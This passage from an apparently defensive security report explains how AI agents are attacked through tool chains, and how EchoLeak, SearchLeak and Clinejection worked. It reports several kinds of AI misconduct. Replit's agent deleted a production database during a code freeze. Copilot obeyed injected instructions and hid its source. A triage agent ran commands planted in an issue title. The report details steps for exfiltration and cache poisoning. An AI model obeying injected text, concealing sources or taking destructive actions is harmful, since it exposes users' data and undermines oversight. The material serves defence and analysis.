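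Meta also acknowledges that the rule does not address agents' mistakes, hallucinations or excessive privileges, and does not stop a manipulated agent from misinforming its user. It notes that users may confirm a warning without reading it. One author later called the rule a minimum bar for preventing the worst effects of prompt injection.

The Rule of Two doesn't cover agents' mistakes, which is a large exclusion. One of Meta's examples is an internal coding agent in the [BC] configuration. It changes production systems with as few human approvals as its developers can manage, and a filter admits only data from approved authors. This agent satisfies the rule, but one wrong command could still destroy a database. Replit's coding agent deleted a production database with more than 1,200 executives' records during a freeze on code changes, with no attacker involved.

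Combining tools can also leak data without an attack. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) tested models on harmless tasks that required combining results from several tools. The models leaked sensitive information in 78.7% of tasks that combined two results and in 93.4% of those that combined five. They completed more than 97% of the tasks regardless of how many results they had to combine, so a user would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

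### How quickly chains multiply

Suppose an employee's assistant has ten tools. Three read untrusted content (web pages, incoming email and customer reviews), four read private data (files, contracts, sales records and source code), and three send data out (email, chat and web forms). A theft needs one tool from each group, so the number of three-step chains is

3 × 4 × 3 = 36

If the employee connects one more sending tool, the number of chains rises by 12, to 3 × 4 × 4 = 48. A reviewer who examines only the new tool won't see any of these new chains, because each also includes two previously approved tools.

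These figures count only chains that begin with the untrusted content. An agent may also read the private file before the malicious page, and counting that order would double both totals.

Doubling the number of tools in every group multiplies the number of chains by eight, to 6 × 8 × 6 = 288. If the employee instead removes one of the three original sending tools, 24 chains remain, and removing two leaves 12. Only removing all three brings the count to zero, which is why designers following the Rule of Two give up a whole property instead of just trimming the list of tools.

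An assistant with 36 chains is not 36 times as dangerous as an assistant with one, because an attacker needs only one that works and some combinations are so odd that a model is unlikely to follow them.

### A survey of 12,230 MCP tools

In 2025, researchers surveyed 12,230 MCP tools to find out how many could serve in such a chain. They crawled two sites that list MCP servers and one list on GitHub, and kept 1,360 servers that a single standard command can start. Their program then connected to each server and requested its tools' names, descriptions and parameters.

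A language model read each server's tools together and picked out those that could fetch outside text, read private data or send data out. Three human reviewers checked its labels and settled disagreements by majority vote. This stage flagged 5,666 tools, or 46%, as potentially risky.

A description shows only what a tool is supposed to do, so the researchers also tested whether the flagged tools worked. They planted fake secrets and controlled web content where they could, had AI applications such as the code editor Cursor call each tool by name, and examined the logs. They confirmed that 1,062 tools could be used in an attack chain, which is 8.7% of the whole sample and fewer than one in five of the flagged tools.

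| Role in the chain | Typical tool | Confirmed tools | Servers with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads untrusted content | Fetches a web page | 487 | 128 |
| Reads private data | Opens a local file | 406 | 155 |
| Sends data out | Sends an email | 190 | 96 |

The tool counts add up to more than 1,062 because 19 tools have more than one role. The other 1,043 have only one, as expected, since most tools perform one function, such as `read_file` or `send_mail`, and have a short description that a model can use to choose between them. Only two tools could fill all three roles. A tool that executes any command can do so because it can download a page, open a file and upload it.

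Single-stage tools still form complete chains because the user's application assembles the toolset. If somebody connects a web server, a file server and an email server, the application presents all their tools to the same model. The model can then read a page, open a file and copy the file's text into an email. The servers never communicate with one another, and each does only what it advertises. The survey's totals allow about 37.6 million chains (487 × 406 × 190), although any one user's installed tools can form only a tiny fraction of them.

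The researchers built ten chains from popular tools to test whether they worked in practice. Nine combined tools from different servers, and one used a single Microsoft 365 server. The researchers hid instructions in content, turned off approval prompts, and asked Cursor to fetch the content. Nine of the ten chains leaked data at least once in ten attempts, and 36 of the 100 attempts succeeded.

The one chain that never worked required the model to read a web page, look up a work plan and then publish it as the name of a folder in a music collection. The researchers concluded that chains work better when the tools have related purposes. An office worker's tools usually do, so an attack that chains them is more likely to succeed.

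The choice of model mattered even more. The researchers tried one chain, from a web page to a local file to Gmail, with several models and applications. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each resisted all 75 attempts, while Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked the file in 53 of 75 and DeepSeek R1 in 45 of 60. The installed tools made the theft possible, but whether it happened depended on the model's resistance. All four models date from 2025, so the rates are out of date.

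### From published tools to real deployments

The 8.7% is a share of published tools, not the share of agents or companies at risk. The survey counted an abandoned tool the same as one with a million users. It did not establish which tools people install together, which credentials they supply, or whether they have a firewall or approval screen that could stop an attack.

The figure may undercount usable tools. About 30% of the servers required accounts with outside services that the researchers could not easily open, and others needed complicated software or failed to run. Some of the 4,604 flagged but unconfirmed tools may therefore work in an attack. The sample is also small by current standards. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) covers 177,000 MCP tools, more than 14 times as many.

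The survey's three roles also follow the trifecta rather than the broader Rule of Two, so a tool that can only delete or overwrite things does not fit any of them. Such tools are common. According to Security Boulevard's *The Half of Agent Security You’re Not Governing* (2026), the security company Noma analysed hundreds of popular MCP servers and found that 60% could change state or data, the most common risky capability.

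In the survey, two of the 96 servers that could send data out had all three capabilities an attacker needs. Noma put the share much higher, at half, according to Help Net Security.

Part of the gap probably comes from how tools were labelled. In the survey's Microsoft 365 chain, one mail tool served as the source of untrusted text and another as the source of private data, though a tool that reads a mailbox normally supplies both. The survey also required a working demonstration. Neither figure is a good estimate for deployed agents, but a company reviewing its own tools should count as broadly as Noma did. An attacker who can email the user gets both capabilities from one mail tool.

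*An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) later examined 1,723 open-source applications that call such tools and found that 62.8% run an enabled tool without asking for approval. The survey's tests without approval prompts were therefore realistic for most of these applications, though the study counted applications, not users.

Of the projects, 77.2% let users switch servers or tools on and off, and 20.0% have neither that control nor an approval step. But a list of permitted tools does little against attacks that chain tools together. A user may have sensible reasons to enable a web reader, a file reader and an email sender individually, but together they form the trifecta.

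Flaws in ordinary agent software also tend to involve several tools. *ChainFuzzer* (2026) searches for these flaws by starting from tools whose inputs can reach a dangerous operation, such as running a command or querying a database, and working back to the tools that could supply those inputs. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) cites automated tests of 20 open-source agent applications with 998 tools. The tests confirmed 365 vulnerabilities, 302 of which (83%) appeared only when more than one tool ran.

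### Checking tools as a set

A program can check the whole set of tools each time somebody adds one. In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) built a checker for skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that extend a coding agent. They collected 1,520 skills from ClawHub, a public registry, and checked each against ten forbidden combinations of capabilities, such as reading files and sending data over the network. Of these, 651 passed when checked individually.

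Those 651 skills form 211,575 pairs, and the checker flagged 22.25% of them as forbidden in combination. A person audited 200 of the flagged combinations, and the results implied that only about 18% of all flags were real risks. On a further assumption, Wang and colleagues estimate that about 4% of all pairs, or some 8,600, are dangerous even though each skill in them had passed inspection.

Evidence on whether agents act on such combinations is mixed. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026) found in controlled tests that skills with almost no risk alone led to successful attacks more than 33% of the time when combined. Wang and colleagues directly asked models to download and run a suspicious file. Claude Haiku 4.5 began the task in all 39 trials and completed it in 36, Opus 4.7 stopped after the download, and Sonnet 4.6 refused.

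In a separate control, however, models complied most often with no skills installed. The skills evidently weren't needed, presumably because the agent's built-in tools could already download and run a file. A check of the set therefore has to include these built-in tools, which are easy to forget because nobody chose to install them.

Because such a checker raises four false alarms for every real one, it is better used to trigger a review or move a tool into a separate session than to block installations. McKerchar recommends treating any change to an agent's tools as a high-privilege action. The agent may propose a new tool in a pull request, but a person decides whether to merge it. Companies that let agents install MCP servers by themselves should stop doing so now.

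McKerchar suggests wrapping each of the most sensitive connections in a separate process that holds the credential and makes only fixed kinds of request to approved addresses. The agent can choose the tool and its parameters but cannot send the data elsewhere. A strict list of permitted destinations for all traffic could remove the trifecta but would also prevent an agent from doing open-ended research on the web.

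Meta proposes that tools declare their Rule of Two properties, so that an application can allow a call, refuse it or ask for approval depending on what else the agent has done in the session. The application could also check these properties before first calling a tool discovered at run time. This would work only if the declarations were accurate, and a malicious server can make false ones.

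## A scripted integration: the EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot

In a scripted integration, developers choose every step before the system runs, which makes it the easiest of the three patterns to secure. Suppose a shop's program passes each support ticket to a model and asks for one of five labels: billing, delivery, returns, technical or other. The program then puts the ticket in the matching team's queue, or leaves it for a person to sort if the model's answer isn't on the list.

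An attacker can write anything in a ticket and may take full control of the model's answer, but the program accepts only five answers, so the worst result is a wrong label. The attacker can't steal anything either, because the only customer data in the model's input is the attacker's own ticket.

Restricting the output would help even if somebody carelessly added a secret to the input. A free-text answer could reveal a whole six-digit PIN at once, whereas a choice among five labels carries at most log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits of information. Because the PIN has a million possible values, the attacker would need at least nine tickets to extract it (5^8 = 390,625 and 5^9 = 1,953,125), plus some way to see which queue each ticket landed in.

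This is safe only as long as the label does nothing but pick a queue. If "returns" triggered an automatic refund, a wrong label would cost the shop money.

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their company's email, files and chats, followed a similar basic sequence of steps in early 2025. But its model read private data and wrote free text, and the EchoLeak flaw depended on both.

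### From an outside email to the attacker's server

In January 2025, researchers at the company Aim Security reported to Microsoft that an outsider could steal data from Copilot by sending an employee one email. Microsoft registered the flaw as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The researchers' own account, by Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes this flow:

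1. The attacker's email arrives in the employee's mailbox and waits there.
2. The employee asks Copilot an ordinary work question. Copilot searches the mailbox, stored files, internal sites and chat history, and adds whatever looks relevant to the model's input. This includes the attacker's email.
3. The model follows the email's instructions. It picks out the most sensitive information in its input and writes an answer containing an image, with that information inside the image's web address.
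4. The employee's browser displays the answer and automatically requests the image.
5. The request goes to a Microsoft Teams service, which fetches the address on the browser's behalf and so delivers the data to the attacker's server.

Such an attack is called "zero-click" because the victim doesn't have to click a link or even open the email. The victim does have to ask Copilot something, and Copilot has to retrieve the email as relevant to the request. To make this more likely, the researchers wrote a long email with sections on many everyday office subjects, and in their demonstration Copilot retrieved it for questions on various topics.

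Microsoft had safeguards along this route, and the researchers got past each of them. A classifier checked incoming text for injected instructions, but the researchers addressed the email's requests to the human recipient and never mentioned an AI. A filter removed outside links and images from answers but missed those written in a less common syntax. The page's content security policy let the browser load images only from listed domains. The attacker's server wasn't listed, but the Teams service was, and it would fetch any address it received. Copilot would normally have cited the email as a source, but the email included an instruction not to mention it, which Copilot followed.

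Anything in the model's input could leak this way, including the earlier conversation and every document Copilot had fetched for the question. Copilot could also search everything the employee had permission to read, so far more data was within reach.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May 2025, before the public disclosure on June 11. Customers didn't have to do anything. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited the flaw, and Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed the flaw had affected no customers. Microsoft was well placed to check, because the stolen data would have passed through its Teams service.

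Researchers demonstrated EchoLeak, a serious flaw with no known victims. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft scored its severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5.

### How much of the sequence was fixed in advance

According to Microsoft's training material, Copilot takes the user's prompt, adds related company data, runs the model, checks the response and returns it to the app. EchoLeak needed only these steps. On its own, this path is a fixed sequence, which puts it at level 1 on NVIDIA's scale.

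Copilot as a whole was less scripted. Microsoft's documentation from November 2024 describes an orchestrator, the software that coordinates Copilot's work, which lets the model request more data and choose a plugin to get it. The orchestrator returns each result to the model in a "continuous reasoning loop" until the model decides to answer. In an outside analysis, security researchers at Zenity Labs similarly found that a model chose the plugin, the function and its inputs.

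*Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier attack, from February 2024, that used this freedom. A phishing email made Copilot search the inbox for sensitive information and put it into a link as invisible characters. The victim still had to click the link. Microsoft fixed the flaw that July.

It is less clear whether EchoLeak also depended on the model's choices. Reddy and Gujral write that the email could make Copilot access internal files, which suggests that the attacker could direct the search. In Ravia's account, the email's instructions selected from information already in the model's input. If Ravia is right, a fully scripted Copilot would have leaked the same data, because its fixed steps already included everything needed for the theft. The script would have prevented the attacker from adding steps, such as another search or a payment.

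The distinction also affects how much data an attack can expose. With fixed retrieval, one successful attack exposes whatever Copilot fetched for one question. If injected text can start new searches, the attacker can look for passwords or contracts unrelated to the employee's question.

### The display layer as a sending tool

Reddy and Gujral point out that Copilot could not send email by itself. A reviewer who listed the model's tools might have found no way for it to contact an outsider and concluded that private data was safe inside the company.

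The browser provided the missing ability to send data out, as it did in the developer-forum attack that NVIDIA described. If the model puts a secret into an image's address, the browser sends the secret when it loads the image to display the answer.

Microsoft's classification of EchoLeak fits this explanation. According to the public record, republished by the vulnerability database GCVE, the flaw belongs to a class in which a program fails to neutralise special elements in output before another component uses it. The model's answer was harmless as text but became dangerous when the browser treated part of it as an address to load.

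If the display layer counts as a tool, Copilot had all three elements of the lethal trifecta. Willison (2025) called EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Those attacks usually sent the stolen data out through a link that the user clicked, but EchoLeak required no click.

### Which controls would have broken the chain

Developers can apply five controls to a scripted flow, but not all of them would have stopped EchoLeak.

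| Control | Would it have broken EchoLeak? | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing each flow by hand | Only if it led to another fix | The trace has to continue beyond the model's answer |
| Reordering the steps | No | The display step always comes last |
| Keeping outside content apart from private content | Yes, if code enforces it | Copilot could no longer combine the two in one answer |
| Restricting output to fixed types | Yes | A general assistant needs free text |
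| Blocking automatic loading of outside links and images | Yes, including loads through a relay | Clickable links remain |

To trace the flow, a reviewer would have had to follow the email from the mailbox to the model, the browser and the Teams service. The reviewer would also have had to check what each site allowed by the content security policy does with a URL it receives. It would have been easy to skip this check after seeing that the policy limited images to approved sites. The policy that Ravia published has 29 distinct entries, and several allow every site under a domain.

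Reordering the steps would not have helped, because the sensitive step was showing the answer, and Copilot has to read the source material before it can answer.

Separation is more promising, but how it is done matters. Reddy and Gujral suggest marking outside text with tags and telling the model not to follow commands inside them. Microsoft uses a similar technique called spotlighting, which marks or encodes untrusted text. Microsoft (2025) classes spotlighting as a probabilistic defence, meaning that it makes an attack less likely to succeed but doesn't rule it out. A deterministic defence guarantees that a particular attack will fail, whatever the model does.

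Code can separate the material deterministically by running the model twice, once on internal documents and once on outside mail, and showing the two answers side by side. The attacker's email would then never share an input with the internal documents. But outside mail is often confidential too, and an attacker could still use a malicious email to try to steal a customer's complaint or a bank's security code from another message in the same batch. Copilot would also no longer be able to compare a supplier's emailed quote with the internal budget.

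For most assistants, restricting what the answer can contain is probably the better tradeoff. Copilot can't reply with one of five labels, but it could reply in plain text with no working links or images. If employees need links to the source documents, the model can give document numbers, and ordinary code can look up the addresses. A manipulated model could still give a false answer. It could also include a secret, but only the employee would see it, and they already have access to it.

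Blocking automatic image loading would have stopped the zero-click version with less disruption. But the researchers' first version used a link, and it would still have worked on an employee who clicked it. A program that blocks images should also remove links whose addresses the model wrote.

Willison thinks the route out is generally the easiest part of the trifecta to remove. EchoLeak supports this view, because Copilot needed email and company files to do its job but could have answered most questions without loading an image from an address the model wrote.

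### Why approved-domain lists fail

Microsoft's list failed because an approved service relayed requests to servers that weren't on the list. In ForcedLeak, the attack on Salesforce's Agentforce through a public web form, the company's list included an expired Salesforce-related domain that was on sale for as little as $5, according to The Hacker News (2025). Salesforce regained control of the domain and began enforcing a list of trusted addresses for its agents' output.

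Some products also check where an address came from. Glean, which makes a workplace assistant, documents a control that flags a link as fabricated if it appears in neither the conversation nor any tool's output. This would catch many leaks, because an address containing a stolen secret is usually one the model has just made up. But the control also accepts any link to a domain on a company's trusted list. If that list included Teams, an EchoLeak-style address through the Teams relay could pass.

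Salesforce's newer assistant, Agentforce Coworker, is stricter by default. It removes web addresses until an administrator approves their source, according to *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)*. This limits the initial exposure, but each approval adds a domain that somebody has to check for relays and keep from expiring.

### Microsoft's fix and a similar flaw a year later

According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft's changes to Copilot included stripping embedded images and the overlooked type of link from incoming outside content. They add that the patches reportedly let customers restrict Copilot's use of external communications in certain contexts. Those restrictions reduce what Copilot can do, but they don't depend on the model recognising an attack.

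Microsoft's description of its defences, published the month after the disclosure, doesn't mention EchoLeak by name but covers the same route. Microsoft says it deterministically blocked data theft through images after a report from the security researcher Johann Rehberger, and took similar steps against certain untrusted links. It also recommends access controls, such as labelling sensitive files and setting a policy that prevents Copilot from summarising them.

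Ravia writes that, as far as the researchers knew, no administrator's setting could have prevented EchoLeak. Customers who can't change how Copilot displays its answers can still use labels and narrower permissions to keep some files out of the model's input, which could have reduced the loss.

In June 2026, the security company Varonis disclosed another leak through Copilot's display. *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack that began when an employee clicked a link to a genuine Microsoft site. Copilot treated text in the link as a prompt to search the employee's mail and put a message's subject line into an image address. The subject line alone can be valuable because many services put login codes there.

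Copilot turned dangerous output into harmless text only after the model had finished writing. The page displayed the answer as it arrived, so the browser requested the image before the clean-up began. Bing, an approved domain, then fetched the attacker's address. A year earlier, Ravia had published a list of approved domains that included Bing.

Microsoft rated SearchLeak critical. Its June 4 advisory, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), classes the flaw as command injection. According to ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click*, Microsoft fixed it on its servers and there were no reports of active exploitation.

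EchoLeak and SearchLeak need partly different controls. Keeping outside email apart from company files would not have stopped SearchLeak, because the instructions arrived in the employee's own prompt. Cleaning each piece of the answer before displaying it, as Varonis recommends, would have helped in this case by removing the image. Varonis also advises companies to treat any approved domain that fetches user-supplied addresses as a possible route for leaking data. A display layer that never loads an address written by the model would have stopped both attacks, even if nobody at Microsoft had known about the relays in Teams and Bing.

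Display controls do not restrict an agent that can browse the web by itself. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* also covers ShadowLeak, an attack that used a crafted email to instruct ChatGPT's Deep Research agent to find sensitive data in a connected Gmail inbox and visit a web address containing that data. The request came from the research service, not the user's browser, so a company monitoring its employees' computers might have seen no trace of the theft.

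## An agent inside a fixed workflow: the compromise of Cline's releases

In February 2026, somebody published an unauthorised version of Cline, an open-source AI coding assistant with a claimed five million installs. Two months earlier, Cline's maintainers had added an agent to one of their automated workflows. The workflow always started the same way, as a scripted integration does, but the agent inside it could choose its own steps.

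### What the triage agent could reach

Cline's developers store their code on GitHub, a site where anyone with an account can open an issue, a public message reporting a bug or requesting a feature. GitHub also runs workflows, which are files that specify an event, such as a new issue, and the steps to run when it happens. The steps run on a temporary machine called a runner.

On December 21, 2025, Cline's maintainers added a workflow that started Anthropic's Claude whenever any GitHub user opened an issue, so that the model could analyse the problem and reply. The security researcher Adnan Khan later described the setup in *Clinejection*. The workflow pasted the issue's title into the model's prompt and gave the model eight tools, including a command line that could run any program on the runner. Claude Opus 4.5, the model Cline had chosen, ran Khan's harmless test code in every attempt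 on a copy of the repository.

The maintainers had restricted the job in other ways. Its GitHub token could read the code and write to issues but not change the code, and the only secret the job held directly was a key for Anthropic's API. The publishing credentials belonged to a different workflow, which released a test version of Cline every night.

But both workflows had access to the same build cache, which stores downloaded software packages for later builds to reuse. The nightly job loaded packages from this cache, so anyone who could replace them could run code in the job that held the publishing credentials. GitHub calls this cache poisoning. The triage job had no permission to delete or overwrite cached packages. However, GitHub deletes the least recently used packages when a repository's cache exceeds 10 GB, and in November 2025 it began doing so immediately instead of once a day.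 A job could therefore overfill the cache to force out the genuine packages, then replace them, all within a single run.

The "nightly" credentials were also more powerful than their name suggested, because they could publish production releases. The VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX, two stores for editor extensions, tie a publishing token to the publisher, and Cline used one publisher for both its nightly and production versions. On npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages, a token can be limited to one package, but Cline released both versions of its command-line program under the same package name.

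| Component | Who or what could influence it | What it could reach |
|---|---|---|
| Triage agent | Anyone who opened an issue | Public issues, the internet, one Anthropic API key, the build cache |
| Build cache | Any workflow on the main branch | Every job that loads packages from it |
| Nightly release job | The packages in the cache | Publishing tokens for npm and both extension stores |
| Publishing tokens | Anyone with a copy | Test and production releases |

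### From the first report to the unauthorised package

Khan reported the flaw on January 1, 2026, through GitHub's private reporting system and by email. Khan wrote again on January 8, messaged Cline's chief executive on January 18 and sent a last email on February 7, but received only a ticket number that appeared to be automatic. Khan published the findings on February 9. Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials.

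Cline replaced the tokens for the extension stores. On npm, staff deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active, according to *Post-mortem*, the company's own account by Rizwan (2026). They checked npm's management page for the organisation, which showed no active tokens, but that page did not list the exposed one.

The next day, Khan received an anonymous email from somebody who claimed to have working npm and OpenVSX credentials for Cline, and forwarded it to the company. Cline replied on February 11 that it had revoked every old token. At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on February 17, somebody used an npm token that was still valid to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program.

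The new version installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent, on the user's computer without asking. Cline's program was identical to the previous release. The official advisory, OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), records that Cline released a clean version at 11:23 a.m. and marked the unauthorised one as deprecated at 11:30, about eight hours after it appeared.

The security company StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads in that time (Likhith (2026), in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*). A headline that LWN repeated, *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), counts each download as a separate machine, but one build server can download a package many times a day. StepSecurity's count is plausible, since a report quoted in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* puts Cline's npm downloads at around 90,000 a week, or about 4,300 in eight hours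 (90,000 × 8/168). Nobody has published the number of computers affected. Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, according to The Hacker News (2026).

The advisory rates the incident's severity as low. Likhith considered OpenClaw dangerous to install because its background service can run commands on the computer, but Henrik Plate of the security company Endor Labs told The Hacker News that the installation did not set up or start that service. The harm seems to have been small because the intruder chose a mild payload, as no security control limited what the package could contain. *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026), by Cline's security partner Snyk, points out that an attacker could have put a backdoor in the editor extension, which updates automatically for many users. The tokens needed to do this were within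 the triage agent's reach for 50 days. Cline audited its releases from that period and found no unauthorised extension.

### What is known about the theft

Nobody has publicly confirmed how the intruder got the npm token. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* states this, and Rizwan's post-mortem describes only what an attacker could have done through the triage agent.

The circumstantial evidence is fairly strong. Between January 31 and February 3, several of Cline's nightly release jobs failed in a way that Khan recognised as a sign of cache poisoning, possibly with a research tool that Khan had written and published. Khan thought the triage agent was the most obvious entry point but was not certain.

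Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, reconstructed the attack using an AI investigation tool and public archives of GitHub activity. The archives contain an issue opened on January 28 and closed about five minutes later. Its title copied the tests in Khan's copy of the repository, which was public at the time. Bargury concludes with high confidence that the account behind the issue stole the token. The archived issue shows that somebody tried the attack, but not that the agent obeyed or that the token left the nightly job.

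The Hacker News and Willison (2026) treat it as established that the intruder went through the agent. The AI Incident Database writes that the intruder "reportedly" did so, which fits the evidence better. If Bargury's dates are right, the theft happened before Khan's public disclosure but nearly four weeks after the private report that could have prevented it.

### A fixed trigger does not make a scripted integration

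Cline's workflow file looked like a script. It fixed the event that started the job, the prompt text around the issue's title, and the tools available to the agent. A diagram of the workflow would have shown a single path in which an issue arrives, the agent runs, and the job ends.

The diagram's middle step is misleading because Claude chose its own commands once the agent started. "The agent runs" therefore stood for any sequence of commands the runner would accept. In NVIDIA's terms, the workflow was a level 1 chain with a level 3 agent as one of its steps. The fixed steps before and after the agent did not limit which commands it could run. Rizwan writes that the arrangement was "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access", meaning access to the command line.

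With a fixed list of labels, like the shop's for its support tickets, and ordinary code to check the model's answer against it, the same malicious title could only have caused a wrong label. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a workflow in the repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in which one job asks an agent for labels and a second job passes the agent's answer to a script. An attacker can try to manipulate how the agent uses its own tools, or manipulate its answer so that the script does something harmful.

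The researchers built a program that traces both routes and ran it on 13,392 workflows from 10,792 repositories. It flagged 519 possible vulnerabilities, and the researchers confirmed 496 of them as exploitable under their assumptions, about one for every 27 workflows. Of those 496, 343 were previously unknown. They reported 187 cases to maintainers and received 26 responses, so Cline's silence was fairly typical.

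Such workflows have since become common. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) found about 30,300 workflow files on GitHub that refer to Anthropic's Claude action, the component Cline used. It also tested 11 kinds of attack on live workflows built on products from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. Every provider's product was vulnerable to at least one serious attack in the configurations tested.

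Some of those attacks get around much of newer models' resistance to injected text. Coding agents look for a configuration file with a particular name and treat its contents as the operator's instructions. In the tests, an outsider added such a file to a proposed code change, and the agent reviewing the change loaded the file before starting the review. Training a model to resist instructions in the text of an issue offers less protection here, because the agent's own software presents the file's contents as the operator's instructions.

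### How tools compose through shared storage

A conventional review of the triage job would start with its tools, permissions and secrets. The tools could run programs and browse the web, the GitHub token could write to issues, and the only secret was an API key. A reviewer might reasonably conclude that, at worst, an attacker could post unwanted comments, steal the API key and run up charges on it.

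The triage job could write to the cache that the nightly job read from, so the output of the first became the input of the second even though neither called the other. The nightly job held the publishing tokens, which put Cline's releases inside the agent's reachable surface (everything it can get to). The cache was not on the agent's list of tools, and SafeDep's *Cache Poisoning Through pull_request_target* explains that GitHub's workflow permissions did not cover it either, so a job described as read-only could still write to it.

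Meta's Rule of Two is misleading here if a team applies it to each job separately. Leaving aside the API key, the triage job processed untrusted input [A] and could change state [C]. The nightly job had sensitive credentials [B] and could publish software [C]. Each job had only two of the three properties until the cache carried untrusted content into the nightly job, giving it all three. The nightly job contained no model, so a review limited to the company's AI systems would have skipped it.

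The delay makes such a connection harder to notice. An attacker could poison the cache in the afternoon and wait for the release job to run at about 2 a.m. UTC, long after the agent's session had ended and its runner was gone. Approval screens and taint marks that last for one session would no longer have applied to the data by then.

Willison writes that both workflows used the same cache key, the label under which a job stores and finds packages. According to Khan and Rizwan, the attack did not require the triage job to use caching, because code running in any workflow could write under any key. Renaming the key would therefore not have separated the two jobs.

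Khan (2024) had found the underlying problem before agents were involved. *The Monsters in Your Build Cache* describes workflows that ran outsiders' code with a read-only token and no secrets. These looked like false alarms until Khan realised that they could reach other workflows through the cache. An agent with a command line makes such an attack easier to start, because the attacker can write a sentence in an issue instead of having to get code into a workflow.

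Runners have other shared storage besides caches. Isbarov and colleagues found that the standard step for copying a repository onto the runner could leave the GitHub token in a settings file, where an agent that ran later could read it. To see whether simulated tests would catch such problems, they compared three existing security benchmarks with live runs. Of the 14 attacks that worked in the live runs, one benchmark predicted four and the other two predicted none. The simulations lacked the files and settings that earlier steps leave on a real runner.

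### Which link each fix cuts

An attack that follows the same route as the one on Cline works only if every step succeeds, so a fix that blocks one step can stop it. The fixes differ in what they leave exposed.

| Fix | Link it cuts | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Let only trusted users trigger the agent | Stranger to agent | An attack from a trusted user's account |
| Remove the command line and file-writing tools | Agent to cache | Wrong replies and leaks through the remaining tools |
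| Make the cache read-only for jobs that outsiders can trigger | Agent to cache | Poisoning through a more trusted job |
| Use no shared cache in release jobs | Cache to publishing credentials | Theft of the triage job's own API key |
| Publish test versions under a separate identity | Test credentials to production releases | A malicious test version |
| Replace stored tokens with short-lived credentials | Stolen credential to later release | Publishing from inside a compromised release job |
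| Require a person to approve each release | Release job to users | A bad release that the approver misses |

Restricting who can trigger the agent stops the attack earliest, but it suits triage poorly because most people who report bugs are outsiders. Requiring approval before each run has a similar drawback. Isbarov and colleagues note that it blocks every attack they studied when the maintainer refuses, but if the maintainer agrees, the agent is as exposed as before. Of the 1,033 AI-related components that Wang and colleagues examined, only 21 had a setting for who could call them, so many developers never had the option of restricting the trigger. According to Tenki, a company that sells an AI code reviewer, Anthropic's example of a triage workflow was open to everyone even though its security documentation described that setting as risky. In June 2026, GitHub added policies that control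 who can trigger workflows across a repository or a whole organisation.

A triage agent loses very little without a command line. Khan recommended allowing only file reading and the few GitHub functions the task needs, and Cline has said that its future automation will be read-only with no command line. But even reading files can be dangerous. Microsoft (2026) found that Anthropic's action isolated the command line from the runner's secrets but not the file-reading tool, which could open them. Anthropic fixed this in May. Microsoft also saw somebody test an attack on a bot that had no command line, only tools to search files, read them and propose changes. The bot proposed a documentation page containing malicious code, which would have affected visitors if a maintainer had accepted the change.

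Keeping the cache out of release jobs is probably the most worthwhile of these fixes, because it works no matter how the attacker got into the cache and makes each build only a few minutes slower. Cline did this on February 9. GitHub then restricted which jobs can write to the cache. GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) explains that since June, a job gets read-only access if outsiders can trigger it and it runs with the main branch's cache. The announcement does not mention new issues by name as a trigger, but Cline's triage job met both conditions.

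With separate publishing identities, an attacker who stole a token from the nightly job could have reached only users of the test version, provided that Cline also used a separate npm package and a separate publisher account in the extension stores. Microsoft similarly advises using one key per workflow, with the minimum permissions.

Short-lived credentials give a thief less time to use them, and in this case weeks may have passed between the theft and the release. The release job proves its identity to npm and receives a credential that soon expires, so it doesn't need to store a token. Cline now publishes only this way. Likhith reports that earlier releases had already used this method, which suggests that the old token still worked alongside it. Plate therefore advises maintainers to disable old tokens as well. StepSecurity flagged version 2.3.0 within 14 minutes, partly because it lacked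 the proof of where it was built that earlier releases had carried.

In May 2026, an attack on TanStack, a set of popular JavaScript packages, showed the limit of this fix. InfoQ (2026) reports that attackers used a poisoned cache to get into the release process, obtained short-lived credentials there and published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes. They did not have to steal a stored npm token, so a team that removes its tokens but keeps a shared cache in its release job is still open to this attack. GitHub's optional staged publishing, introduced the same month, holds each new npm release until a person approves it with a second login factor.

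Cline also now requires staff to test a credential itself when revoking it, instead of relying on a management page. Doing this on February 9 would have prevented the February 17 release, even if the intruder had already had the token for weeks.

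## An API call written by the model: the deletion of PocketOS's database

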